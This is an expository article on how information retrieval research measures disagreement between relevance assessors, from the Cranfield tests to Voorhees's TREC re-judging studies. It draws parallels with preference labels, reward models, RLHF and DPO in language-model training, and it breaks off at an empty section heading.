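# Relevance judgments in information retrieval and what they show about preference labels

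## Relevance judgments and preference labels: what each is and how it is used

A relevance judgment is a person's decision about whether, or how well, a document answers a given information need. Researchers in information retrieval, the field that studies search systems, have collected these judgments since the 1950s to compare systems. A preference label records which of two answers to a prompt a person thought was better. AI developers collect preference labels to train language models, usually by first training a reward model on the labels. The reward model learns to score any answer, and its scores then guide the language model's training.

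Relevance judgments and preference labels both come from individual people, and people disagree. In search, the disagreement has done surprisingly little harm. When researchers replace one person's relevance judgments with another's, the systems' scores change, sometimes by a lot, but their order mostly stays the same. This result may not mean that a reward model can safely learn from one person's label per item.

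That depends on what happens to a label after somebody has given it, and the two fields do quite different things with theirs.

### Test collections and pooling

Researchers compare search systems on a test collection. The design goes back to experiments at Cranfield in England around 1960 and has hardly changed since. Sanderson (2010), in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*, lists its components as a set of documents, a set of topics and a set of relevance judgments. A topic is a written information need, often much longer than a typical search query. For example, one topic concerns the impact of foreign textile imports on the US textile industry, and comes with a paragraph explaining that the impact may be good or bad and that the industry includes everything from raw materials to finished goods. The relevance judgments, called "qrels", record which documents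 are relevant to which topics. The people who make them are called assessors.

To test a system, researchers load the documents into it, submit each topic and save the ranked lists it returns. The lists for all the topics make up a run. The researchers then look up the run's documents in the judgment set and compute a score. Nobody has to read the new system's output, so a collection can be used for years.

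The judging is the costly part. The early collections were small enough for people to check every document against every topic. With gigabytes of newspaper text they cannot, and the usual way out is pooling, in which assessors judge only the top results of many different systems. The best-known pools come from TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, a yearly evaluation that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run since 1992. In its early years the procedure went like this:

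1. The organisers sent the documents and 50 topics to research groups.
2. Each group returned its runs, with at most 1,000 documents per topic.
3. For each topic, the organisers merged the top documents of the runs, usually the top 100 of each, into one pool without duplicates.
4. An assessor, where possible the person who had written the topic, judged every document in the pool. The organisers sorted the pool by document number, so that the assessor could not tell how high any system had placed a document.
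5. Every document outside the pool counted as not relevant.

Each topic typically has one assessor. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) give cost as the main reason in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, and add that several studies of disagreement have supported using one assessor. TREC's assessors also counted a document as relevant if any piece of it was, however small, so they judged many borderline documents relevant. Sanderson reports that when Sormunen regraded the judgments for 38 TREC topics, about half of the relevant documents were only marginally relevant.

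For convenience, every document outside the pool is counted as not relevant, although some are relevant. Voorhees, in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, cites a 1998 study by Zobel which found that TREC's pools did miss relevant documents, but that these were spread roughly evenly across systems, so a system that had contributed nothing to the pool suffered no particular disadvantage. She concludes that bias is much worse than incompleteness, and that a small, fair set of judgments is better than a larger one that may favour some systems. This reasoning holds only because the judgments are used to compare systems. For Voorhees, the absolute score means nothing by itself, and a difference between assessors matters only if it changes how the systems compare.

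### Scoring a ranked list

Suppose a pool holds ten documents and two assessors judge all of them for the same topic (R stands for relevant):

| Document | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor A | R | – | R | – | R | – | – | R | – | – |
| Assessor B | R | – | R | R | – | – | – | R | R | – |

A search system returns five documents in the order 3, 7, 1, 5, 2. Assessor A judged the documents at ranks 1, 3 and 4 relevant, as well as document 8, which the system missed.

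Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant, here 3/5 or 0.60. Recall is the share of relevant documents that the system returned, here 3/4 or 0.75. Neither depends on the order of the five documents, and order is most of what a search system has to offer. Average precision takes it into account. It is the precision at the rank of each relevant document, averaged over all the relevant documents, with a zero for each one the system missed:

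$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{1} + \frac{2}{3} + \frac{3}{4} + 0\right) = 0.60$$

When assessors give grades instead of a yes or no, researchers often use normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). It adds up the grades of the returned documents, giving less weight to those further down the list, and divides by the total for the best possible order. In the first version Sanderson gives, each grade from rank 2 onwards is divided by the base-2 logarithm of its rank. If A had given documents 1 and 3 two points each and documents 5 and 8 one point each, the list would score 2 + 0 + 2/1.58 + 1/2 + 0 = 3.76. The ideal order would score 5.13, so nDCG is 0.73.

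Scoring the same list by assessor B's judgments lowers its average precision from 0.60 to 0.33, because it contains only two of the five documents that B accepts as relevant (3 and 1). A rival system that returns 4, 9, 3, 7, 6 gets 0.08 from A's judgments and 0.60 from B's, so it beats the first system only when B's judgments are used. This kind of reversal, where a new judgment set changes which of two systems scores higher, is called a swap.

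On a single topic, then, which system wins can depend on how one person reads the question. Researchers therefore average the scores over all the topics, and the mean of average precision over topics (MAP) became one of the field's standard measures. The plain mean gives some topics more weight than others. Robertson, quoted by Sanderson, pointed out that a rise from 0.25 to 0.5 on one topic moves MAP five times as far as a rise from 0.05 to 0.1 on another, though both scores double.

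### Measuring agreement

Statements that assessors disagree, or that rankings hold, need numbers behind them. The field uses two for people and one for rankings.

Overlap is the simplest. It is the number of documents that all the assessors call relevant, divided by the number that at least one of them calls relevant:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

In the example, both assessors accept documents 1, 3 and 8, and at least one accepts each of 1, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 9, so the overlap is 3/6, or 0.5. Real assessors agreed slightly less in the four re-judging experiments that Parry and colleagues tabulate, where the overlap ranges from 0.15 to 0.49.

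Kappa corrects for luck. Two people who ticked boxes at random would still agree on some documents, and kappa measures how far the actual agreement exceeds that:

$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}$$

P(A) is the share of documents on which the assessors agree, and P(E) is the share on which they would agree by chance. The two assessors agree on seven of the ten documents, so P(A) is 0.7. Of their 20 decisions, nine are "relevant", so P(E) is 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505, and kappa is 0.39. The textbook section *Assessing relevance* (2008) gives a rule of thumb that kappa above 0.8 is good agreement, 0.67 to 0.8 is fair, and anything lower is a doubtful basis for an evaluation. According to the same section, relevance judgments normally fall in the fair range.

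Kappa may show fair agreement when overlap is below one half partly because it gives credit for documents that both assessors reject, which overlap ignores. If the example included another 90 plainly irrelevant documents and both assessors rejected them all, overlap would stay at 0.5 but kappa would rise from 0.39 to 0.65, with the original judgments unchanged. Kappas from different studies are therefore hard to compare without knowing how many easy rejections each set contained.

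For rankings of systems the standard measure is Kendall's tau. Take every pair of systems, count the pairs that stand in the same order in both rankings (C) and those that stand in opposite order (D), and divide the difference by the number of pairs among the N systems:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{N(N-1)/2}$$

Suppose assessor A's judgments rank four systems as W, X, Y, Z and assessor B's rank them as W, Y, X, Z. Of the six pairs of systems, five are in the same order in both rankings and one, X and Y, is swapped, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1. In *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008) interpret tau more simply as 2p − 1, where p is the chance that a randomly chosen pair is in the same order in both rankings.

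By convention, researchers treat two rankings as equivalent once tau reaches 0.9. At that level, one pair in twenty may still be in the wrong order, or about 61 of the 1,225 pairs among 50 systems. Whether this matters depends on which pairs are reversed, and tau doesn't measure that. Yilmaz and colleagues ranked the systems of the 1999 TREC using judgments pooled from only the top six documents of each run, then compared the result with the official ranking. Tau was 0.898 overall but 0.156 among the ten best systems, which is not far from what a random order would give. A high tau is therefore useful to someone weeding out poor systems but may be of little help in choosing between the two best, so any claim that rankings are stable needs some care.

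### From preference labels to a reward model

Preference labels come from annotators, who see a prompt and two answers and pick the better one. Some projects also ask how much better it is, and others have annotators score each answer separately, then derive the preference from the difference in scores. In each case, the result is a prompt x with a chosen answer and a rejected one.

An annotator's choice usually can't be checked against a fact. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgments that people make under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity, and adds that an annotator may reward confidence in a wrong answer. Datasets with several labels per pair show how much annotators differ. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two of these, MultiPref with four annotators per pair and HelpSteer2 with three to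 five. Agreement, measured by a kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Even when a pair has several labels, the reward model may not be trained on the disagreement, because developers commonly reduce the labels to the majority's choice first.

A reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. Annotators never supply such numbers, only choices, so developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

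$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 2 points gives 0.88. Training then adjusts the reward model so that the choices the annotators actually made become as probable as possible. For each pair with chosen answer y_c and rejected answer y_r, the loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

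If the model already scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13 and training changes the model very little. If it scores the chosen answer 2 points below, the loss is 2.13 and the correction is large, even when the model ranked the pair correctly and the annotator chose the wrong answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that developers usually train on the labels only once, because further passes tend to cause overfitting, where the model fits the particular examples at the expense of new ones.

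The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 points to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. The labels therefore don't show whether a 3 on one prompt is as good as a 3 on another. They also don't determine the scores for kinds of answer that no annotator compared, so the model's scores for those answers are extrapolations.

### How the scores train a policy

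The language model that developers want to improve is the policy. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Then the cycle repeats. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

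The first term is the average reward of the policy π. The second is a penalty that grows as the policy's answers drift from those of a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this stage, and β sets the penalty's weight. One reason for the penalty is that the reward model is accurate only for answers resembling the ones it learned from. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly once the policy has improved and its answers look different, so the team at Meta gathered fresh preference labels on the newest model's answers before each new round of tuning.

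There is a shorter route. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy on the preference labels with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward function, the policy that best meets the goal above has a known form, and one can turn the equation around and write the reward in terms of the policy: up to a constant for each prompt, it equals β log(π/π_ref), a measure of how much more likely the policy makes an answer than the reference model does. The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, where only differences count. What remains is the same loss as before, with the policy's own probabilities in place of the scores:

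$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

So DPO removes a stage but keeps the assumption about how people choose, and a questionable label now acts on the policy directly.

Besides human preference labels, developers now also use feedback from tasks where a program can check the answer, and from judge models, which are language models that stand in for the human annotator or assessor. According to Lambert, preference labels from models work about as well as human ones in academic studies, yet the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. He lists as an open question whether disagreement between annotators is noise or a signal.

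### One score per system, one score per answer

Both fields depend on fallible people, and both use only relative scores. A test collection has to put systems in the right order, and a reward model has to put answers to the same prompt in the right order. Test collections have a good record, but other differences between the fields make that record less directly encouraging for reward models.

But the things being ranked are different. A search system's score is a mean over perhaps 50 topics, each with many judged documents. In the worked example, switching from assessor A to assessor B lowered the first system's score on one topic by 0.27. That lowers its mean over 50 topics by only about 0.005, and assessor B's judgments may well raise its score on some of the other topics. The experimenter then compares the means to see which system came first, and the judgments are not used again.

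A reward model gives each answer a separate score, including answers that no annotator has seen. The training step uses that score, so an error in it is not offset by results on other topics, as it can be in a retrieval evaluation. The policy also changes during training, unlike a submitted retrieval run. It moves towards answers that score well, so it will produce more of any type of answer that the reward model overrates.

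Training a reward model also averages over labels, so this argument is not decisive against reward models. The loss is a sum over all the labelled pairs, and a model trained on each label once cannot memorise every annotator's mistakes. If annotators err in different directions, much of the error may cancel, and the score for a new answer could be better than any single label used in training. If many of them share a bias, such as favouring long or confident answers, more labels of the same sort will only teach the model that bias more reliably. The analogy with search therefore depends on how annotators' errors are distributed, and on how much of the remaining error a policy can find and exploit.

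## The Cranfield tests and the first re-judging experiments

The first recorded attempt to compare two retrieval systems, made in the United States in 1953, broke down because the people running it could not agree on which documents were relevant. C. D. Gull published an account in 1956. One team came from the Armed Services Technical Information Agency (ASTIA), whose staff indexed technical reports under subject headings, as a library would. The other came from Documentation Inc., the company of Mortimer Taube, who had developed a rival method called Uniterm. Uniterm described each report by single words, which the searcher combined. Each team indexed the same 15,000 documents, searched them for the same 98 requests and decided for itself which documents were relevant.

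*Interactive Information Retrieval* (Borlund, 2013) reports that ASTIA's team found 2,220 relevant documents and Taube's found 1,560, but only 580 were on both lists. That is 18% of the 3,200 documents that at least one team had accepted. Some of the gap comes from searching rather than judging, since a team could not accept a document it had not retrieved. After going through each other's finds, the teams agreed on 1,390 documents and still disagreed about 1,577.

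Saracevic (2008) reports a final agreement rate of 30.9% in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*. Borlund's counts suggest that this is the share of documents at first on only one list that the teams later agreed to accept (810 of 2,620). Measured as overlap, the final agreement was higher, at 47% (1,390 of 2,967), and later researchers have worked with lower overlap than that.

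So the test probably failed because the teams had no procedure for settling disputes and each judged its own results, not because of how much they disagreed. A team that judged its own results generously raised its system's score. Borlund quotes the information scientist David Ellis, who points out that ASTIA's indexers had reason to dislike a system that turned their skilled job into a clerical one, while Documentation Inc. had military contracts to win. The teams never finished the comparison. Cleverdon (1991), in *The Significance of the Cranfield Tests on Index Languages*, recalls that after two days of meetings they were still arguing about what the first request meant.

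### How the Cranfield tests set relevance

Cyril Cleverdon, the librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield, designed his first large test, Cranfield I, to avoid such arguments. His team indexed 18,000 aeronautics papers in four ways: by a standard library classification, by an alphabetical subject index, by a faceted classification, which builds up subjects from parts, and by Uniterm. Several hundred people in 58 organisations supplied 1,200 questions. Each question started from one paper in the collection, the source document, and a search succeeded if it found that paper. This avoided disputes over relevance, which was the purpose of the method according to Robertson (2008), in *On the history of evaluation in IR*.

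All four systems found the source document in roughly 74% to 82% of searches, with Uniterm slightly ahead and the faceted classification last. When the team tried a different card-index layout for the faceted classification, it moved from last place to first. The gaps were small enough that implementation details could change the order.

Don Swanson of the University of Chicago was the most persistent critic. He objected that a real searcher usually has no source document, and that a question written from a paper is too close to that paper. If people borrowed a paper's wording for their questions, this could also have favored systems that index by words over those that index by concepts. Sparck Jones, in *The Cranfield tests*, takes the worry seriously but points out that nobody had shown source-document questions to behave differently from ordinary ones. Many later tests of other kinds also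 found little difference between indexing methods. She thought the real weakness of Cranfield I was that it measured recall and ignored precision.

She also describes a complaint about a companion test, in which Cleverdon compared the faceted classification with an elaborate index from Western Reserve University. The critic claimed that the Western Reserve index started out behind but overtook its rival as the test came to rely on real relevance judgments. In his own summary, Cleverdon reported that it did significantly worse. Either way, people were already arguing about whether the method of setting relevance could determine which index won.

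For Cranfield II, Cleverdon gave up source documents and went back to human judgment, with one person responsible for each question. He asked some 200 authors to state, as a question, the problem their recent research paper addressed, and to add other questions that had come up during the work. The authors then rated the papers they had cited, on a five-point scale, for relevance to each question. Those cited papers became the collection of 1,400 documents. Six students spent three months screening the documents against 279 questions, and sent anything that looked relevant to the question's author for a final decision. Robertson notes that nobody tried to get agreement between assessors. Saracevic thinks the whole field learned from Gull's test never to use more than one assessor per question.

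The test compared 29 index languages, or vocabularies for describing documents. The results surprised Cleverdon, who had expected elaborate vocabularies to beat plain words. *Aslib Cranfield research project*, the volume of test results, reports that the eight languages that used single words did best, the six based on an engineering thesaurus came next, and the fifteen built on longer concepts did worst. On normalised recall, a score that rises as relevant documents come earlier in the results, single words taken straight from the documents got 65.00. Merging different forms of the same word raised that only to 65.82, and the worst concept language got 44.64.

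Many people found this hard to believe, and some questioned the relevance judgments. Swanson argued in 1971 that the way Cleverdon had obtained them had influenced the results, and Stephen Harter published a critical evaluation of the same judgments that year. A student skimming 1,400 documents could easily notice the ones that shared words with the question and miss relevant ones that didn't, which would favour indexing by single words. The students' screening was supposed to catch nearly every relevant document, and Robertson says there was much argument about whether it did.

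### Cleverdon's new assessors

Cleverdon had already checked whether the relevance decisions had produced the unexpected results, in *The effect of variations in relevance assessments in comparative experimental tests* (1970). Three experts in aerodynamics separately judged documents for 42 of the Cranfield II questions. Cleverdon then recalculated the scores of 19 index languages under each expert's judgments and compared the three new rank orders with the original one. The correlations were 0.92, 0.92 and 0.94.

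The amount of movement that allows depends on the coefficient. If it was Kendall's tau, about seven of the 171 pairs of languages changed order. If it was Spearman's coefficient, which is calculated from squared differences in rank, a language typically moved by about two places. In both cases the broad groups would stay where they were. Cleverdon's conclusion was about these groups. He concluded that new relevance judgments did not significantly affect the superiority of single-word languages. This is easier to establish than the exact order, because in the original results the best and worst languages were more than 20 points apart, while the top six were within two points of one another.

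The check shows that the authors' personal opinions about relevance did not create the result, but it is a much weaker answer to the objection about missed documents. As Saracevic describes it, the experts judged documents that searches had retrieved for those questions. If the students had overlooked a class of relevant documents, three new opinions might not have corrected the omission.

### Lesk and Salton's explanation

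Michael Lesk and Gerard Salton had published a similar experiment in 1968, using Salton's SMART system, one of the first to rank documents by computer. Eight people wrote 48 topics between them and judged all 1,268 abstracts in a library-science collection against their own topics. Each then judged six topics that somebody else had written, so every topic had two complete sets of judgments. Agreement between the two sets was only about 30%.

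Lesk and Salton scored three retrieval methods with four judgment sets: the topic writers' judgments, the second assessors' judgments, the documents both had accepted, and the documents either had accepted. The three methods came out in the same order every time. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the last two sets are combinations of the first two and add little independent evidence. Three methods also have only six possible orders, so a random order would match the first set's order one time in six.

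Their explanation is more valuable than the result. According to Sanderson, they found that the two assessors disagreed mostly about documents far down the rankings, which have little effect on the usual measures, since these depend mainly on the top. Documents near the top tended to resemble the topic closely and were easier to judge.

A made-up example using average precision shows how two systems can keep their order when assessors disagree. Suppose both assessors accept three documents, which system X places at ranks 1, 2 and 3 and system Y at ranks 1, 3 and 5. X scores 1.00 and Y scores 0.76. If one assessor also accepts a fourth document, which X has at rank 40 and Y at rank 50, the scores under that assessor's judgments fall to 0.78 and 0.59. X still scores higher, because neither system ranked the disputed document highly and both lose a little under a quarter of their score. If Y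 had put that document at rank 2, Y would have scored higher than X.

This explanation suggests that the result may not carry over to preference labels. An annotator compares two answers, and the label goes into the training loss whether the choice was easy or hard. There is no long tail of low-ranked answers where disagreement would do little damage.

### Exceptions in three later experiments

Three more groups tested Lesk and Salton's finding before the end of the 1990s, and each found some kind of exception. In 1979 T. V. Kazhdan tested it on 2,600 electrical engineering documents and 60 topics, with one set of judgments from a single expert and another from a group of thirty. Seven ways of representing the documents kept the same order under both sets, apart from one change of rank.

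Robert Burgin's 1992 experiment used a medical collection of 1,239 documents on cystic fibrosis, with 100 topics and four sets of relevance judgments. One set came from the topics' author, and the others from nine other researchers, four postdoctoral fellows and a medical bibliographer. Agreement between the sets was 40%. Averaged over all the topics, the performance of six document representations did not differ noticeably from one judgment set to another, though it often did on individual topics. Burgin also cited an earlier study with a contrary result, but Sanderson could not find it.

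Burgin's two findings are compatible if the assessors disagreed at random, favouring no method on average. An assessor's judgments would then help one method on one topic and a different method on another, and most of these effects would cancel over 100 topics. A reward model scores answers one at a time, so the closer comparison may be Burgin's results for single topics, where the choice of assessor did matter.

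In 1996, Peter Wallis and James Thom reported the clearest case of new relevance judgments changing the order of retrieval techniques. They took seven topics from an already judged collection of computer science papers and asked two new assessors to each judge 80 top-ranked documents per topic. They then compared two techniques using three sets of relevant documents: those from the old judgments, those both new assessors accepted, and those at least one of them accepted. The three sets did not all put the techniques in the same order, although each technique's scores were close under all three.

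Agreement in that experiment was 48%, well above Lesk and Salton's 30%, yet the order of the techniques was no more stable. The small number of topics probably explains the instability better than disagreement between assessors does. A change of 0.27 in the score on one topic moves a mean over seven topics by almost 0.04, but a mean over 50 by only about 0.005. A shift of 0.04 could easily reverse the order of two techniques with nearly equal scores.

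### Harter's objection and Saracevic's answer

In 1996 Harter returned to the problem with a broader criticism, arguing that relevance judgments vary greatly with the circumstances in which people make them. He said researchers could no longer simply assume that this variation did not harm their measurements. He knew of the experiments by Lesk and Salton, Cleverdon, Kazhdan and Burgin, but mostly dismissed them for "their lack of involvement with the variables associated with real users".

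There was good evidence that such variables matter. Saracevic describes a 1964 experiment in which 46 technical professionals judged the same reports and patents twice, a month apart. They agreed with their own earlier judgments only 54% of the time when they saw full documents, and 70% when they saw only citations. In 1967 Alan Rees and Douglas Schultz had 153 people judge 16 documents for a diabetes research project. Agreement was 40% among medical librarians who did not do searches and 58% among medical researchers.

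The best reading of Harter's objection is that if the people who make the judgments differ from real users in some consistent way, replacing one expert with another won't reveal it. Both experts may differ from users in the same way, and the order of the systems will then look stable. None of the four experiments he discussed can rule out such a difference.

Sanderson singles out a more encouraging result from Rees and Schultz. Their seven groups agreed almost perfectly on the relative order of the documents, even though people within each group often disagreed about how relevant a document was. Preference labels are relative judgments too, but the result may not extend to them, because the agreement was between groups of 14 to 29 people and a preference label often records one person's choice.

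Saracevic reviewed the evidence in 2008 and disagreed with Harter's dismissal of the experiments. He counted seven, including two by Voorhees on TREC data, and believed there were no others. He concluded from them that disagreement between assessors has little or no effect on how systems compare, under laboratory conditions and on average. By limiting the conclusion to laboratory conditions, he conceded much of Harter's point. He called the conclusion a hypothesis because the experiments used different criteria and measures, and he said that averaging influences the result or even explains it. He also pointed out that search systems had improved greatly over the decades in which researchers relied on these tests. That offers some reassurance about the tests, though he acknowledged that the improvement was partly due to better technology.

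One of Saracevic's exceptions, a 2001 study by Voorhees, is different in kind from the others. When she counted only highly relevant web pages, the order of the systems changed, because some were better at finding those pages than at finding relevant pages in general. This doesn't necessarily contradict her earlier finding that rankings are stable, though Saracevic says it does. Her earlier work changed the people who applied a standard, while this study changed the standard itself. Changing the standard can help some systems on topic after topic, and averaging over topics doesn't remove that effect.

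The five experiments apart from Voorhees's were small:

| Experiment | Topics | Methods compared | Pairs of methods | Agreement between assessors | Order under new judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesk and Salton | 48 | 3 | 3 | 30% | Same |
| Cleverdon | 42 | 19 | 171 | Not reported | Correlation of 0.92 to 0.94 |
| Kazhdan | 60 | 7 | 21 | Not reported | Same, with one change |
| Burgin | 100 | 6 | 15 | 40% | No noticeable change on average |
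| Wallis and Thom | 7 | 2 | 1 | 48% | Changed |

The four experiments other than Cleverdon's cover only 40 pairs of methods. They mostly compared different ways of describing the same documents, not search systems built by separate groups. Voorhees was the first to try the same test on dozens of competing systems, using re-judged topics from TREC-4 and TREC-6.

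## Voorhees's re-judging of TREC-4 and TREC-6

TREC used one assessor per topic, a practice its organisers took from much smaller experiments. With 50 topics, one person's reading of one topic decided 2% of every system's score. Voorhees, who worked at NIST, wanted to know whether different assessors would have produced a different ranking of systems. The first results appeared in a conference paper (Voorhees, 1998), and the full study followed in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000).

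### Three assessors for each TREC-4 topic

In TREC-4, held in 1995, the author of each topic judged its pool, as usual. Two more TREC assessors then judged each topic independently. According to NIST, 14 people took part, and some judged more topics than others. The pools were too large to reread in full, so each new assessor saw at most 200 documents that the author had accepted and 200 that the author had rejected, chosen at random if there were more. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012), a re-analysis of the same data, reports that these samples covered 91% of the accepted documents and 14% of the rejected ones, averaged over topics. One topic was dropped because a new assessor found nothing relevant to it, which left 48.

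Some of the disagreements were extreme. According to a page of students' comments on the study, *26-Sep Voorhees. Variations in relevance judgments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness* (2013), Topic 219's author judged 133 documents relevant. One new assessor rejected 78 of them. The other rejected all 133 and accepted one other document, so the three had no relevant document in common.

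Over all the topics, the overlap between the topic author and the new assessors was 0.421 for one set and 0.494 for the other. Agreement can also be measured by treating the documents one assessor accepted as search results and scoring them by another assessor's judgments. *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012), an evaluation with student assessors, quotes Voorhees's figures of 0.605 to 0.819 for precision and 0.528 to 0.695 for recall. She concluded that 65% precision at 65% recall is a practical ceiling for search systems, since people agree with one another only about that well. The two measures are consistent, because precision and recall of 0.65 imply an overlap of 0.65/(2 − 0.65), or 0.48. A system that scored far above the ceiling would probably be matching one assessor's habits and might be no better for anyone else.

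### A hundred thousand judgment sets

With three people's decisions on each of 48 topics, there are 3^48, or about 8 × 10^22, ways to compose a judgment set that uses one assessor per topic. Each is a set TREC could have ended up with if it had assigned people to topics differently. Voorhees compared them as follows:

1. For each topic, pick one of the three assessors at random and take that person's judgments. Repeat this to get 100,000 judgment sets.
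2. Add two special sets: the union, which counts a document as relevant if any assessor accepted it, and the intersection, which requires all three to accept it.
3. Score the 33 runs with each judgment set, and rank them by mean average precision.
4. Compare the rankings using Kendall's tau.

NIST's *Consistency*, a slide summarising the work, gives a mean tau of 0.938. On average, then, about 3% of the pairs of runs, or roughly 16 of 528, are in opposite order under two judgment sets. The slide lists similar results for other topic sets, measures and types of assessor, and for judgments that combine a group's opinions.

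Voorhees also estimated a swap probability for each pair of runs, which is the share of judgment sets that reverse the order most sets give. It can't exceed one half. The 3% implied by tau is how often two judgment sets order a pair differently, so the average swap probability must lie between about 1.5% and 3%. Swap probabilities varied widely between pairs. Automatic runs were more stable than manual ones, in which a person had helped at some stage, for example by rewording the query. A manual run may reflect its maker's own idea of relevance, which an assessor may not share.

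Two features of the design made the test easier than a complete change of assessors would have been. Two random mixes pick the same person for a third of the topics on average, so about 16 of the 48 topics had identical judgments in both. The new assessors also never saw most of the documents that the topic's author had rejected. The topic authors had accepted 8.2% of the documents, and *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* estimates that the first new assessor, given the whole pool, would have accepted another 4.8% that the topic authors had rejected. Most of those never entered the alternative judgment sets. A full second reading might have lowered tau somewhat, though it is hard to say by how much.

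### The University of Waterloo's judgments for TREC-6

All the TREC-4 assessors worked for NIST and had similar backgrounds, so they could have shared habits that mixing their judgments would not reveal. For TREC-6, Voorhees could test judgments made outside NIST. A team at the University of Waterloo in Canada had prepared its entry by searching interactively for each topic, judging the documents near the top of the results and refining the searches. Voorhees used the team's judgments as a second set to rank the 74 runs again.

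Waterloo's assessors had graded documents as relevant, not relevant or "iffy". Voorhees counted the iffy documents as not relevant. She also left out topics with fewer than five relevant documents, because average precision is erratic when there are so few. If a topic has one relevant document and a system moves it from rank 1 to rank 2, the score falls from 1.0 to 0.5. One of the students objected that removing such topics makes the hypothesis easier to confirm. The objection is fair, because people often search for something that only one or two documents contain, and the TREC-6 result provides little evidence about how well a test collection ranks systems for those searches.

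Agreement was lower in TREC-6 than in TREC-4. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* reports a mean overlap of 0.328 on the documents that both groups had judged. Waterloo's documents were not a random sample, so this figure can't be extended to the whole pool. The two rankings of runs still had a tau of about 0.89, which means that about 150 of the 2,701 pairs of runs were in opposite order.

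Waterloo had a stake in the result, as the two teams in Gull's test did. It had used its judgments to guide its own run, so they could easily favour that run. But the run also came first under NIST's judgments, so its high rank did not depend on Waterloo's own judgments.

The lower tau in TREC-6 is probably closer to the value to expect when one group of assessors replaces another. No topic kept its old assessor, and the two groups had different backgrounds and ways of working. This tau is also just below the conventional threshold of 0.9.

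### Which comparison each figure describes

Later papers quote different numbers from Voorhees's study, mostly because they describe different comparisons. *Assessors Agreement* (Palotti, Zuccon and colleagues, 2016) gives a tau range of 0.89 to 0.95 for TREC-4 and TREC-6 together. Parry and colleagues list an overlap of 0.36 and a tau of 0.890 for the study. That tau is too low to be the TREC-4 mean and almost certainly comes from TREC-6. The source of the 0.36 overlap is less clear, but it may also be TREC-6, calculated differently from the 0.328 in the re-analysis.

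| Figure | Collection | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap 0.42 and 0.49 | TREC-4 | The topic's author with each new assessor, on the re-judged sample |
| Overlap 0.30 | TREC-4 | All three assessors at once, on the re-judged sample |
| Overlap 0.295 and 0.35 | TREC-4 | The topic's author with each new assessor, estimated for the whole pool |
| Overlap 0.33 | TREC-6 | NIST with Waterloo, on documents both judged |
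| Overlap 0.36 | Probably TREC-6 | Probably NIST with Waterloo |
| Tau 0.938 | TREC-4 | Mean over rankings from different judgment sets |
| Tau 0.89 | TREC-6 | Ranking from NIST's judgments with ranking from Waterloo's |

The two TREC-4 figures near 0.30 are close only by coincidence. One is low because it requires a third person to agree, and the other because it accounts for rejected documents that the new assessors did not see, some of which they would have accepted.

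### Question answering in TREC-8

In TREC-8, systems had to answer factual questions with short pieces of text, and assessors decided whether each piece contained the answer. A system could return five ranked pieces per question. It scored 1 divided by the rank of the first correct piece, or zero if none was correct. Voorhees and Tice (2000), in *Building a Question Answering Test Collection*, found legitimate differences of opinion about whether a response answered even these factual questions.

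Three assessors judged each of the 198 questions, and the researchers again built judgment sets by choosing one assessor's judgments per question. They sampled 100,003 of the 3^198 possible sets, according to NIST's *Judgment Sets (“Qrels”)*. NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* reports a mean tau of 0.9632 between rankings, calculated on a subsample of 1,000 sets, which corresponds to about 15 swapped pairs out of roughly 820. The researchers also had an adjudicated set, which settled the differences between the three assessors. Rankings from the single-assessor sets had a mean tau of 0.9563 with the ranking from the adjudicated set, or about 18 swapped pairs.

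The second comparison matters more for anyone deciding how many assessors to pay. Adjudication took three assessors per question and a further step to resolve their differences, but it hardly changed the ranking of systems. The extra opinions might still have corrected the verdict on many individual answers.

### Mixing assessors within a topic

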